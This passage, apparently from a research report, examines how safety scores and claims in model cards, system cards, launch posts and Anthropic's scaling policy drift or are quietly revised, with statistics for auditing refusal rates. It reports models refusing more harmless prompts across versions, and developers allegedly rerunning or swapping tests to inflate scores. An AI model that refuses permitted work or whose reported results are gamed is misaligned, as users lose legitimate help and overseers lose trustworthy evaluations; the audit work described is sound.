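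This measure is generous because some of its keywords are very broad. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords in twelve categories of risk, which they based on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes "weapon" and "nuclear", but also any word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that advertises a model's "coding capabilities" would count. "Capabilities" is also on the list for information security, and these two categories were the most common, with 256 and 288 models. The category for environmental impacts includes any word that begins with "environment", so it would count instructions for setting up a Python environment.

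The 75.2% therefore probably overstates how many cards meaningfully discuss safety. Chae and colleagues themselves found that the safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing what the developer tested or when the safeguards fail. The warnings in the Phi-3 card were of this kind.

The figures are much lower for the hub as a whole. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, studied 456,545 models that were ready to use in June 2024. About 15.9% had documentation of test results from the developer, and 2.2% had documentation of risks. Chae and colleagues' figure of 75.2% is higher because they studied popular models, a year and a half later, with a looser measure. The 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* fall in between. Even 2.2% is about 10,000 models, and their risk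 documentation is more than enough text for an auditor to follow.

Chakraborti and colleagues also asked which developers document risks. Among 7,902 models with enough information, developers who reported test results were much more likely to describe risks as well. But among 789 models that had competed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores that Hugging Face ran, those with higher scores were less likely to have documentation of their risks and limitations. The researchers suspect that competition rewards performance and gives developers little reason to write about weaknesses. They can't prove this from their data, but the finding is a reason not to treat a high score as a sign of careful documentation.

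### What the samples reveal about major developers

Most of these studies provide little evidence about the companies whose safety claims matter most, partly because downloads on the hub are so uneven. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) found that more than 70% of models had no downloads and that 1% of models accounted for 99% of downloads. A random sample of 50,000 models, like the one Castaño and colleagues used to study types of change, would probably contain about 35,000 models with no downloads and only about 500 from that top 1%. An average over the sample mostly reflects hobby projects, student exercises and abandoned experiments.

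Several studies also leave out gated models, which users can download only after the publisher grants access. Jia and colleagues excluded them, as did Chakraborti and colleagues. Ajibode and colleagues dropped 1,497, and name Meta's Llama 2, Google's Gemma and Mistral AI's Mistral as base models they could not collect automatically. Their sample does include many models that other people built from these base models. The number dropped is small, but a study without these models can't show whether Meta, Google and Mistral AI explain changes to their main models better or worse than other developers.

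In their survey of the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found that the amount of safety vocabulary in a card depended mainly on who had published it. Cards from Meta and Google had more, while cards for Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, had less. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. This suggests that each company follows its own house style, and that user demand has not led to fuller documentation for the most popular models.

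But this survey captures the cards on a single day, so it doesn't show how often Meta, Google or Alibaba revised them. Keyword counts also can't distinguish a strong warning from a weak one. The commit studies follow changes over time but don't examine the safety text. None of these studies measures how often a major developer adds, weakens or removes a safety claim after release.

Researchers could find out by comparing the passages on risks, tests and limitations across every past version of the cards for the same 500 models. They would have to read the changes, because a keyword search would not distinguish "we tested for bias" from "we have not tested for bias".

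## Does a published safety result still hold after the model changes?

A model card can show the same safety score for years, even after the publisher replaces the model's weights. Someone has to rerun the test on the new weights to find out whether the score still holds. Researchers have done this for a few open models, mostly by comparing one release with the next, and some found larger differences than chance would explain.

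### Twelve models and five tests

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations of four lines of open chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). The Mistral generations, for example, were versions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Every model answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs cover social bias, ToxiGen covers hateful text, and XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests because they sound dangerous. The researchers asked each question in three ways (plainly, with extra instructions, and with a request to reason before answering), which made 180 evaluations across the twelve models and five tests.

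The audit compares successive releases under one brand name. It does not cover edits within one repository, such as Microsoft's retraining of Phi-3.

Fan and colleagues call their measure the Score Drift Rate:

SDR = 100 × (s_new − s_old)

where s_old and s_new are the scores of two successive generations on one test, on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over the three templates. Yi's score on XSTest rose from 51.6% to 65.2% between its first two generations, so the SDR was +13.6 percentage points. There are 40 such comparisons. Ignoring the signs, the average was 8.00 points.

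Two equally good models would also differ a little, because they would get different questions wrong. To estimate this difference, the researchers pooled each line's answers over its three generations and simulated models that all had the pooled success rate. The simulated difference averaged 2.22 points and exceeded 3.30 only once in a thousand runs. The observed drift was 3.6 times the simulated average.

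The simulation treats the three templates as independent, although they use the same 200 questions. If the second and third templates added no information, the reference level would rise to about 3.8 points, and the observed drift would still be twice as large. Asking every generation the same questions should lower the reference level. Fan and colleagues therefore use the reference level as a point of comparison and don't claim formal statistical significance.

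The average also conceals large differences between the lines, which one can work out from the published scores:

| Line | Average change | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.3 points | TruthfulQA, 51.3% to 24.7% |
| Yi | 8.6 points | BBQ, 40.8% to 56.3% |
| Gemma | 8.3 points | BBQ, 30.3% to 65.0% |
| Mistral | 3.7 points | BBQ, 49.7% to 56.2%, and ToxiGen, 63.0% to 69.5% |

Mistral's scores changed only slightly more than the reference level. Some of the Yi and Gemma models also grew between generations, but this explains little of the drift, because models that stayed the same size still drifted by 7.68 points on average. The average drift on ToxiGen and XSTest alone, the two tests closest to safety, was 6.4 points. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 changes, so newer models did not reliably score better.

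An auditor who tests only the oldest and newest versions can miss large changes in between. Qwen's score on BBQ rose from 40.7% to 65.0% and then fell to 43.0%, but a comparison that skips the middle generation shows only a rise of 2.3 points. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in code that language models write, found the same problem in three model families, whose code became less secure at the middle stage and then improved.

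### How far the audit can be trusted

Four of the five tests were not in their standard form, and two of these, ToxiGen and XSTest, used synthetic labels that the researchers derived by rule. Both asked for yes-or-no answers, so they did not measure how often a model refuses in ordinary use. Half of the ToxiGen questions were labelled "toxic", so guessing would score about 50%, and the first Yi model scored 47.3%. Its successors may have become better at recognising hateful text, or only at following the question format.

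The audit limited answers to 64 tokens, which left little room for a model to reason first. If newer models write longer answers, the limit may have cut some of them off and lowered their scores. All the models were small by current standards, with at most 12 billion weights, and ran at reduced precision. The audit supports only the narrow conclusion that nobody should assume a score carries over to the next release. Its 8-point figure is not a general estimate of how much safety changes.

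Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that, for the generations they tested, one version is reasonably representative of its family. They tested 21 open models and had two of the larger ones, a Llama model and a Qwen model, judge the answers. Llama-2-7B refused 6.62% of harmless ToxiGen prompts and Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61%, while both gave harmful answers to less than 0.12% of toxic prompts. Qwen models also behaved consistently from one generation to the next.

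The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. A model can become worse at labelling hateful text without writing more of it. Al Hasan and Biswas also had few generations per family, and the differences they found between families were not statistically significant. Even the small change they found means 30% more refusals of harmless prompts, which some customers would notice.

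A result that holds after one model update may not hold after the next. Among models served through an API, *RefusalBench* (2026) found no measurable change between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but Opus 4.7 then refused more than twice as many harmless biology prompts. The direction of change is also hard to predict. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often.

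### Scores within one repository

Jia and colleagues looked more directly at what happens when a publisher edits an existing repository. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to extract 4,297 test figures for 536 models from successive versions of model cards. At least one reported figure changed for 89 of these models (16.6%). The researchers could not judge 34 of 123 models because the cards did not consistently report the same measures.

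The researchers read the model cards but did not run the models, so an unchanged figure may only mean that nobody repeated the test. One example is Falconsai's nsfw_image_detection, a filter that flags sexual images. Its card gave an accuracy of 98% from November 2023 to May 2025, through several commits. For a filter, an accuracy figure is in effect a safety claim, but a customer can't tell from the card whether Falconsai measured it once or several times.

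Most of the figures in the study are general measures such as accuracy and training loss, which have little to do with safety. The standard for "preserved" behaviour is also loose. Jia and colleagues accept changes in accuracy of up to 15 points, so a filter that fell from 95% to 81% would pass. They also treat the lack of statistically significant average changes as a sign of preserved behaviour. But for text classifiers, the interval for the average change in accuracy ran from a fall of 4.7 points to a rise of 15.4, which is too wide to show that the models stayed the same.

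A single score can also hide a trade-off. Another repository in the study contains a model trained on records of police stops in New York. After its developer changed the training data and settings, the model found 73.4% of the positive cases, up from 70.7%, but 22% of its positive predictions were wrong, up from 18.1%. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 84.8%.

### Why a score on a card changes

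A published score can change even if the model hasn't. The publisher may have corrected a mistake, as Microsoft probably did with GPT-3.5's TruthfulQA score in the Phi-3 card, or may have run the test differently. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test. Different testing software caused the gap, which is nearly twice the average drift that Fan and colleagues found between generations.

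Jiang (2026) found in *Rewarding Success as Risk* that changing a test reversed a safety ranking. VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for models that control robots, adds penalty points when, for example, the robot touches an obstacle or knocks something over. The older scoring program compared some objects with the wrong starting positions, so it could count a teapot as fallen when the robot had never moved. It also checked for falls only if the robot completed its task, so more capable models received more false penalties.

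Jiang scored the same recorded robot runs with the old and new versions of the scoring program, and the order of two competing models reversed. With the old version, the model π0 had an average penalty of 6.4 and SmolVLA had 3.9. With the new one, π0 had 1.1 and SmolVLA had 15.3. The developers had labelled the revision "Bug fix (non-breaking change)", and 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries have scores consistent with the older version. Jiang doesn't treat either order as a true safety ranking, and recommends that every score come with a card identifying the version of the scoring program.

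An auditor can tell whether a safety result changed because of the model or the test by running the old and new models on both the old and new tests. A version history is most useful here because it normally keeps the old weights available for download. If the hashes of the weights, template and settings are all unchanged, the auditor can rule out a change in those files and look at the test instead.

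### A fall in refusals from 96% to 93%

Suppose a card reports that a model refuses 96% of dangerous requests. The publisher then commits new weights, and an auditor who tests both versions finds that the old one refuses 96% and the new one 93%. A standard way to judge the difference is the two-proportion test:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts, and p is the refusal rate across all prompts, 94.5%. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because two equally safe models would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

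| Prompts per version | Refusals before and after | z | 95% interval for the true change | Chance of detecting a real 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 192 and 186 | 1.3 | 1.5-point rise to 7.5-point fall | 26% |
| 500 | 480 and 465 | 2.1 | 0.2- to 5.8-point fall | 55% |
| 900 | 864 and 837 | 2.8 | 0.9- to 5.1-point fall | 80% |

With 200 prompts, the auditor can't rule out chance as the cause of the 3-point fall, but it would be wrong to report that the model is as safe as before, because the data are also compatible with a fall of 7 points. With 500 prompts, the fall is only just significant, and an auditor would miss a real fall of this size almost half the time. A 3-point fall here means that the share of dangerous requests the model answers has risen from 4% to 7%, an increase of 75%.

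The two-proportion test assumes that each version gets its own random set of prompts. An auditor would normally give both versions the same prompts, and Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that a paired test is then more sensitive. They recommend a form of McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts where the two versions behave differently. If b is the number that only the old version refused and c the number that only the new version refused, then approximately

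z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In the example with 200 prompts, b − c is 6. If the only change was that the new version answered six requests the old one had refused, z is 2.4 and the fall is significant. If 14 prompts changed from refused to answered and 8 changed the other way, z is 1.3 and the fall is not significant. The percentages on the card are identical in both cases, so the auditor needs the result for every prompt. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty in typical comparisons by a factor of about 2.2.

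The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. This happens because rounding errors, which can change an answer, depend on the hardware, the software and which other requests the computer is processing at the time. An auditor should therefore run the old version twice and count how many refusals change before attributing any difference to the new weights.

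Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who tests after each of 20 harmless commits, using the 5% threshold, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold, with z at about 3, reduces this to roughly 5% but requires more prompts to detect the same fall. Auditors can also skip commits that don't affect the model's behaviour. Fan and colleagues would repeat the tests after any change to the weights, tokenizer, chat template, model size or training recipe, but not after edits to descriptions. Under this rule, the Phi-3 update required new tests because it changed both the weights and the chat template.

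The auditor should not compare a new result directly with the developer's published 96%, because the developer may have used different prompts or settings. To make a fair comparison, the auditor needs the old weights and enough detail to repeat the original test.

### What an evaluation record needs

Fan and colleagues recommend that a card give the hash of the tested checkpoint and the date of the test. Repeating the test requires more:

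| Item | What to record | Possible error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Commit identifier; hashes of the weights, tokenizer, template, configuration and code | Readers apply the result to a later version |
| Test | Hash of the question set; version of the scoring program and of any model used as a judge | A change in scoring looks like a change in the model |
| Prompts | Exact text, including system messages and worked examples | An easier prompt looks like progress |
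| Settings | Temperature, maximum answer length, numerical precision, software and hardware | A shorter answer limit looks like a worse model |
| Date and tester | When the test ran, who ran it, and whether they work for the developer | Readers take an old result for a new one |
| Raw outputs | Every answer and its score, with a hash of the file | Nobody can check the scoring or run a paired test |

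Raw outputs are easy to neglect. Fan and colleagues kept only the totals for their audit, so nobody can run a paired test on their results. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 published tests on three models and compared the answers one by one, which exposed two faults that total scores would not have revealed. On one test, the published answers from the Pythia model were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. On another, the software had selected different questions because the rows of the data were in a different order.

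*Every Eval Ever* is an attempt to standardise such records through a common file format and a public collection of more than 200,000 results. Its maintainers don't edit accepted records, and they publish corrections separately. The format has fields for most of the items above, including a checksum for the file of raw outputs, but contributors can leave many of them empty. In 98% of the results, the name of the service that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown.

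In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results, largely from the same collection. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, most often the temperature or the maximum answer length. For 180 pairs of model and test that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them. Some of the gaps may exist because software or volunteers copied many results from papers and leaderboards and missed settings described elsewhere. Even so, a reader using the public record can rarely repeat a developer's test.

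Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep test material private, because other people can misuse dangerous prompts or train models to pass the test. A developer can publish the hash of a secret file and show the file to an auditor later, which proves that nobody has changed it since. But the hash does not prove that the developer ran the test on the stated weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that addresses this by running the test in a protected area of a computer. The hardware then signs a statement that contains the result and the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

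The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and had too little memory to run more than a compressed copy of a small model. That copy scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the fuller version, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to cost much less to use. Users would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

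### Evaluation files on the hub

Since February 2026, Hugging Face's Community Evals feature has let publishers store test results as versioned files. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, each result goes into a text file in the .eval_results folder of the repository that holds the model's weights. The score then appears on the model's page and on a leaderboard for that test.

Anyone can propose a result for any model through a pull request, and the page labels it a community result while the request is open. The model's owner can merge the request, but InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the owner can also close it or hide the result, so a developer has some control over whether visitors see an unfavourable score. A "verified" badge means the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with a standard testing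 program.

Git records each change to these files, which is an improvement over a number in a paragraph of a model card. However, only the dataset name, task and score are required. The dataset version, date, source and set-up notes are optional. If the date is missing, the hub uses the time of the commit, which may be months after the test. The published format has no field for the hash of the weights.

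The commit that adds a result records which weights were in the repository at that moment, but it doesn't prove that the tester used them. The result file stays in place when the publisher commits new weights, so an old score can appear on the page of a model that nobody has tested. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, leaderboards list each model by its repository name, which stays the same through every update.

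The tests named in the documentation mostly measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The format would also allow a leaderboard for a safety test, though Hugging Face has to approve each new test before it gets one.

A link to a fuller record can fill some of the gaps. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a program that copies scores to Hugging Face and links each one to its complete record. Before posting, the program looks for existing results on the same test and flags any different score as a conflict. It matches results by dataset and task but not by the version of the weights, so if a publisher retrains a model and its score changes, the program will report a conflict even though both results may be correct.

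## Which quiet revisions have been caught, and how?

Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a model card on a hub. But the largest AI companies publish most of their system cards, launch posts and safety policies on ordinary websites, where they can replace a page or PDF without leaving a public trace. OpenAI made two well-documented revisions on such websites, and Anthropic made one. Outsiders could prove each change because somebody had kept the earlier text.

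### The sentence that left the GPT-4.5 system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. In the first version of the system card, OpenAI (2025) opened the section on dangerous capabilities with "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM". In the same sentence, OpenAI said the model had more than ten times the computational efficiency of GPT-4. A frontier model is one at the leading edge of what AI can do, so a reader could take the sentence as a reason to worry less.

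OpenAI deleted the sentence within hours. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported the deletion the same day and called the reasons "unclear". Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, pointed out the change and linked to the original card, and VentureBeat attached a copy to its report. Another copy comes from OpenAI's file server, so readers can check the wording without relying on journalists.

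An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the line about GPT-4.5 had turned out to be inaccurate, which leaves open which of its three claims (about frontier status, size and efficiency) were wrong. A correction also could not settle whether GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, because people used different criteria. OpenAI had originally argued that it was not, because it did worse than the company's reasoning models on most tests for dangerous capabilities. Interconnects called it a frontier model anyway, mainly because the public had never been able to try a bigger one.

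The deletion did not change the formal risk ratings. The first version of the card and its landing page, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, both rate the model medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The landing page has no note about a revision.

The press accounts conflict on whether this was a revision. Kahn describes the first version as the paper that OpenAI released with the model, while VentureBeat calls it a leak that came before the official card. Companies correct drafts all the time, so correcting a leaked one is much less troubling than changing a published safety document. A public history could have settled this by showing which version OpenAI published first. It would also have shown the other "notable differences" that VentureBeat mentions but doesn't list. It probably wouldn't have given the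 reason for the change, because OpenAI could have made it with a commit message like "Update system card".

### The scores in the GPT-6 Astra launch post

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, in a post with dozens of test scores for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and several rival models. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared copies of the post saved by the Internet Archive and found that scores on five tests had changed by early evening. Some then changed again. The last column below comes from a September 5 copy of the post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

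| Test and model | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | After republication | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
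| Terminal-Bench, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Anthropic's Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The hallucination rate is closest to a safety claim, and OpenAI lists it under "Alignment". ExploitBench is also relevant to risk because it measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

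OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. New York time, withdrew it and then republished it. The company first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage. It finally told Forlini that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the scores. Many readers could not open the link until late afternoon, so most people first saw the version with the 2% hallucination rate.

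OpenAI explained the changes in general terms, saying that scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the software around the model and the run, and that it had made "fixes" so that the numbers were its best estimate of how available models perform.

Noise is a more believable explanation for FrontierMath than it looks. The published percentages all fit a test of 41 questions, each worth 2.4 points. Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% would then mean 32 correct answers instead of 36. But while noise can explain why two runs differ, it does not explain why OpenAI replaced one result with another, gave Fable 5.1 a third score of 83% by the evening of September 4, and returned to the first result a day later.

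OpenAI gave two explanations of its ExploitBench figures that are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that it might restore the 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, which implies that 11.5% overstates Sol's performance. After restoring the 5.5%, OpenAI added a footnote that implies this figure is too low, calling it an artifact of a turn limit that real customers would not face.

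Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means running a test again under different conditions until the score improves. The effect can be large on a short test. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering each of 41 questions correctly. Its score will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 41) = 5.6 percentage points

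and the best of five runs will on average be about 6 points too high. This treats every question as an equal and independent gamble. Real models tend to get the same questions right each time, which makes the effect smaller.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation work at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes. He told Forlini that the checkpoint, the settings and the grading normally keep changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

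TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the changes as mostly favouring Astra, which is fair for the first evening but not for the final result. By September 5, five of the eight figures in the table had returned to their first values. Of the three that stayed changed, one raised Astra's score by 0.2 points and two raised Anthropic's scores by 1.5 and 1.9 points. If OpenAI was trying to make Astra look better, it gave up most of the benefit within two days.

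OpenAI had sent journalists a draft before publication, which gave them another version to compare. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose from 98.6% in the draft to about 99.9% in the published post. The test's makers confirmed the higher score, but only with OpenAI's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that it had printed the 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that Sol had used the standard harness.

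Translations of the post inadvertently preserved different versions of its results, so readers could quote OpenAI correctly in different languages and still disagree. The Lithuanian version gives Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, 90.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where the English post has 87.8%. The Dutch version lists different tests in the same part of the results and gives Opus 5 a score of 93.2% on a science test, compared with 93.7% in English. Perhaps the translators worked from different drafts, or OpenAI updated the languages at different times.

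A public history would have helped more here than with GPT-4.5, because it would have shown every version in order, including any the archive missed. Reporters would not have had to reconstruct the afternoon's changes from six snapshots. The history still could not have shown whether the correct hallucination rate was 4.2% or 2%. The post's text slightly favours 4.2%. OpenAI writes that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its abilities. If this refers to the same test, it matches 12.2% against 4.2% (a ratio of 2.9), not 9.4% against 2% (a ratio of 4.7).

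To go further, an outsider would need to know more about the test. Reuel and Hardy complained that the Astra system card doesn't even give the number of test items. With 100 items, the two rates would mean about four and two errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 items, they would mean 210 and 100 errors, and OpenAI would have to explain what it had done differently.

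### Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level

The third revision was to Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, published in September 2023, sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that require stronger safeguards as models' capabilities become more dangerous. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, and Anthropic committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

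The promise was meant to reduce a company's temptation to write rules that its model happens to pass, by having it write the rules for the next level before it has a model that might reach that level.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company's current policy no longer contained an earlier promise. That policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), had taken effect on May 14. Anthropic had replaced the promise with a general commitment to reevaluate its capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards.

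The evidence was on Anthropic's website, which lists every version of the policy since 2023 with its effective date and a description of the main changes. The entry for version 2.1, effective March 31, 2025, mentions the commitment Anthropic added but not the one it dropped. A redline linked on the same page, a PDF that marks changes in the text, did discuss the change, so Obsolete added a clarification after publishing its article. A reader of the article also pointed to a longer change log at the end of the policy document.

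A spokesperson for Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed the definition of an AI Safety Level (ASL). The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, since the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to oversee the company. After the article appeared, the company added that the policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

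Anthropic is right about the thresholds, since version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes two kinds of ability that would call for more than ASL-3: substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons of mass destruction, and dramatically speeding up AI progress. Obsolete replied that the original promise was more specific and also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that show when a model is nearing the next level.

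The change log partly explains why these disappeared. In the October 2024 entry, Anthropic announced that it would no longer rely on tests chosen in advance. It explained that such tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also announced that "ASL" now meant a set of safeguards rather than a class of models. A careful reader could have worked out from these entries that the 2023 promise no longer fitted the policy, but Anthropic did not say so in its main list, and few people compare a change log with the previous policy.

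The change was therefore only partly quiet, since Anthropic disclosed it, but in a place where readers were unlikely to find it. The company had set itself a higher standard. In version 2.1 it promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log", yet the entry for version 2.0 describes only "the most notable changes". Deciding which changes are notable gives a publisher a good deal of power, even if it uses that power honestly.

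A Git-style history would probably have changed little, because the old versions were already public. Comparing versions by software is also less useful after a rewrite, when nearly every line differs and a promise can most easily disappear unnoticed. The list has redlines for the smaller revisions (2.2, and 3.1 to 3.4) but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Anthropic calls version 3.0, from February 2026, "a comprehensive rewrite". A numbered list of commitments, with each marked as kept, changed or withdrawn, would have exposed this change on the day it happened.

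### Revisions that developers announced

OpenAI and Anthropic have also revised safety documents openly. In the introduction to the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI says it updated the card on April 24, 2026, to add information about safeguards for API customers. Earlier readers can learn from this note that the card changed, but they would need an earlier copy to find the new passages, because the note doesn't identify them or quote the old text.

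OpenAI was uneven in disclosing revisions to its Astra documents. It logged the change when it later expanded the system card's limitations section, but its launch post has no general note about revisions. In the ExploitBench footnote, OpenAI gives both figures and tries to explain them, but does not say that the post once showed the other figure. OpenAI also keeps dated release notes for the models in ChatGPT, where it announced even a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality in January 2026.

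Anthropic's recent policy entries are fuller, and some of them disclose changes that critics might dislike. Anthropic lists five changes for version 3.4 (July 2026). Under one of them, the company must share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Unlike the entry on ASL-4, the list gives both the old rule and the new one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) itself ends with a dated change log that goes back to 2023. Anthropic (2026) also published a separate post explaining its reasons for the February rewrite.

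People may call a change quiet even when the company announced it. When the newsletter's article appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a commenter complained that Anthropic had also "quietly weakened its security requirements" a week before. But Anthropic had logged that change on its website. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. The commenter could fairly object instead to how Anthropic described the change, since it called this "a minor revision" about eight days before releasing the first model that required ASL-3 security.

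Few of these notes are as complete as Anthropic's correction of its BrowseComp score, which gave the old and new scores and the reason for the change. Obsolete came close by stating at the top of its article what it had clarified after publication.

### Why so few cases come from model hubs

Published examples of a hub's commit history exposing a quiet change to a safety claim are hard to find. The Phi-3 update comes fairly close, because Microsoft's release notes omitted the new TruthfulQA score for GPT-3.5, but the new score probably just corrected a copying mistake.

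The shortage has several possible reasons. Few cards on the hub contain specific safety claims, and reporters watch the launches of OpenAI and Anthropic far more closely than the README of a small open model. No large study has read the changes to the cards, so publishers on the hub may also rarely weaken their safety claims.

Some misleading claims involve no revision. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had inflated the scores of its Llama 4 models by testing an internal version and releasing a different one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. Even a perfect version history of the announcement would have shown the same scores throughout. An outsider would have needed hashes of both the tested and the released weights to expose the mismatch.

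### How web archives catch changes, and how they miss them

For documents outside a hub, a web archive usually substitutes for a commit history. The Internet Archive automatically saves timestamped copies of web pages, and anyone can ask it to save a page immediately. The time between copies can range from minutes for a popular page to months for an obscure one.

Two copies with different text prove that the publisher changed the page between them, but not exactly when or how many times. The archive had five copies of the Astra post from between 2:23 and 3:11 p.m., all with a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and the next copy, from about 5:20 p.m., had 2%. OpenAI republished the post during those two hours. If it also posted a third figure and removed it in that time, the archive has no record of it.

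The risk of missing a version is easy to estimate. If an archive checks a page every T hours and a version stays online for d hours, where d is less than T, the chance of catching it is

p = d / T

provided that the timing of the checks has nothing to do with the timing of the change. A version that is online for six hours has a 25% chance of being there for a daily check and a 3.6% chance for a weekly one. The first GPT-4.5 card was online for hours, and the case is well documented mainly because people were waiting for the release and saved the file themselves.

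Infrequent checks can also make a change look like its opposite. An archive that saved the Astra post once a day at 8 p.m. New York time would have recorded 2% on September 3 and 4.2% on September 4. It would have missed the 4.2% that came before the 2%, so OpenAI would have appeared to be correcting a flattering number to a less flattering one.

Anyone who plans to rely on a safety document should save it the day they read it, compute its hash, and ask a public archive to save a copy. They will then have their own copy if the archive's is missing, and can use the archive's to rebut a claim that they altered the file.

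### How policy trackers work

Policy trackers try to notify people when a page changes, while archives only store copies. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms and policies, shows the steps in its entry on the GPT-5.5 system card. The service saved the page at 00:07 UTC on August 20, 2026, and again at 00:10 on August 27, and computed a hash for each copy. The hashes differed, so it split the texts into sentences and compared them. It found one sentence added and one modified, wrote a short summary and rated the change low severity.

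The change was in a short list of links to recent articles, which OpenAI's website shows under the heading "Keep reading", and had nothing to do with the safety of GPT-5.5. A new article had pushed an old one off the list, and the new article's title, "The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead", counted as an added sentence.

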